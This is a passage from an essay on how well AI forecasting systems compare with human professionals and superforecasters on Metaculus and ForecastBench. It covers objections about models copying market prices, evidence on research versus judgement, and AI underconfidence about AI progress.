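In spring 2026 the AI team almost caught up with the Pros, although the trend over the first four seasons had suggested it would fall further behind. The 95% confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, allowed for a small lead on either side. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but when the AI team won, it often won by more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the summer gap was even smaller and far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

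The Pros had a clearer lead individually than as a team. Nine of the ten beat every AI system in the spring, and four did in the summer. The teams may have been closer partly because the Pros could already see and discuss each other's forecasts, so combining them added less than it did for the AI systems, which worked separately. But adding more AI systems helped only up to a point. In the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker systems made its forecasts worse.

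None of this shows that AI forecasts much better than people. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. Parity is consistent with their prediction, but also with the view that AI will keep improving and overtake people. Alexander thinks the next two years should show which view is right.

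### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism of the ForecastBench result came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Not So Fast* pointed out that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on teamwork and updating. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, by Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, noted that newer AI systems answer none of the questions the superforecasters answered.

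The institute had acknowledged in its announcement that the baseline was old, and said that the statistical adjustment linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The Metaculus comparison avoids most of these problems, because people and machines answer the same questions in the same week and the people can talk to each other. Hatch correctly objects that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment superforecasters, but they were also chosen for excellent records.

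Good Judgment also suspected AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis, calculated how well copying would do. The benchmark's index gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always forecasting 50%.

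| Forecasts on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The objection is right about ordinary models. Nearly all their apparent skill came from the market price, and they would have done better by copying it exactly. The objection is much weaker against the leader, Cassi's system. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". They and Cassi's system both seem to have added some information beyond the price, and about the same amount. The evidence for this is thin, because the superforecasters' result rests on 57 resolved questions. None of the 527 entries Dominus tested beat the market convincingly once he allowed for the number of tests.

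Good Judgment's last piece of evidence was a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system matched the market but relied on market prices to do so. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market, and its main example is from September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% probability and market prices implied one in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who often gives probabilities of 100% will eventually be badly wrong.

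### Research against judgement

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In August, he wrote in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that he had changed his mind. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, who know from experience how things tend to go, but he now thinks this hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he had believed. People often rely on it because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates (how often something happened in similar past cases). For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

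Evidence from human forecasters mostly supports his view. In the geopolitical tournaments, the time people spent and how often they updated their forecasts were better predictors of accuracy than intelligence was. The use of comparison classes was the only part of the training clearly linked to accuracy. These findings are only correlations.

Researchers can change one feature of an AI forecaster and measure how its accuracy changes. *FutureEval Spring Results* compared eight models with versions of the same models set to reason for longer, and the longer-reasoning version forecast better in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 256, although the pairs answered the same questions and so aren't fully independent. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes another experiment, in which removing a system's ability to search made its Brier score 3.6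 times worse.

The evidence that calculating base rates helps is weaker. In a survey of people who built systems for Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament, prize-winners who calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38), and so did builders who used more sources of research (0.42). But in a similar survey the next spring, none of the 33 features tested was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

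The model that does the research also matters. During Metaculus' first four seasons, the choice of model affected accuracy most, and simple systems built on the newest models finished in the top five. A more capable model probably both searches better and judges what it finds better, so these results don't show how much each skill contributes. They suggest that general ability matters more than one would guess from de Neufville's argument, or from the modest correlation with intelligence among the tournament volunteers, who were all fairly intelligent.

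An AI system can also research a question well and then make a poor forecast from what it found. In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch (2026) describes a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 that had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections usually drew 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted.

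De Neufville's conclusion therefore seems about half right for people. Someone who spends more time looking up past cases will probably forecast better. But a person with one free evening can't read 212 sources, and has to judge which few are worth reading. Choosing which past cases to compare with also takes judgement, as Kokotajlo and Collier's disagreement over economic growth showed, and AI progress has few obvious precedents.

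### Whether they can forecast AI progress

Nobody has published a test of how well AI forecasters do on questions about AI progress alone. Metaculus' spring questions included some about AI, but the published results are broken down only by question format. A breakdown by subject would not have helped much. If ten of the 99 shared questions had been about AI and had varied as much as the rest, the confidence interval for that group would have been about ±13 points, wide enough to hide a gap as large as the Pros' lead in either season of 2024. Many questions about AI also have little to do with its abilities, such as one that asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

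The few results so far are not encouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one within months, giving the forecast a squared error of 0.90, though anyone who gives many events a 5% chance should expect some of them to happen.

People have even underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. In July Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Cup. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in results published in February, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. In October 2025 the institute had drawn a straight line through past scores that put parity in November 2026, only about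 four months too late.

AI forecasters may share this caution, and some of it comes from their instructions. Metaculus tells the model in its prompt that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice on a site where about two-thirds of yes-or-no questions resolve as no, but it could be bad for predicting benchmark scores that double in a year. The models may also have picked up caution from their training text, much of which predates AI's current abilities. Schwarz suggests another cause, that companies train models not to sound overconfident.

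No experiment has separated these explanations, and it isn't certain that the systems are too cautious in general. Schwarz's examples came from an audit of 130 of the system's worst forecasts, so they can't show how often it makes this mistake. In one of them, the system erred in the opposite direction, giving an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% when it fell by about 5%.

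Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance very fast doesn't seem to fix the problem. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what else would follow.

That is a serious weakness for anyone who wants advice, because the most useful questions about AI are conditional. A government might ask how likely a serious accident is if it does or doesn't pass a certain law. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. In November, its experts thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new test is some months away. The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one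 decision and see what difference it makes.

AI systems' long-range forecasts are almost untested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting several years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. Testing today's models on past events is a poor substitute, because their training data may include the outcomes and they can't reliably forecast as if it didn't. A model trained only on data up to 2022 could be tested fairly on later events, but it would be a much weaker forecaster than the models people now want to trust.

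Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His own movement has put much of its money and energy into achieving such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at. This is a reasonable argument, because AI specialists have beaten superforecasters on AI before. But a good forecaster would also be expected to give a low number for a treaty with no precedent, and Alexander admitted that he was rejecting the systems the first time they really challenged his views.
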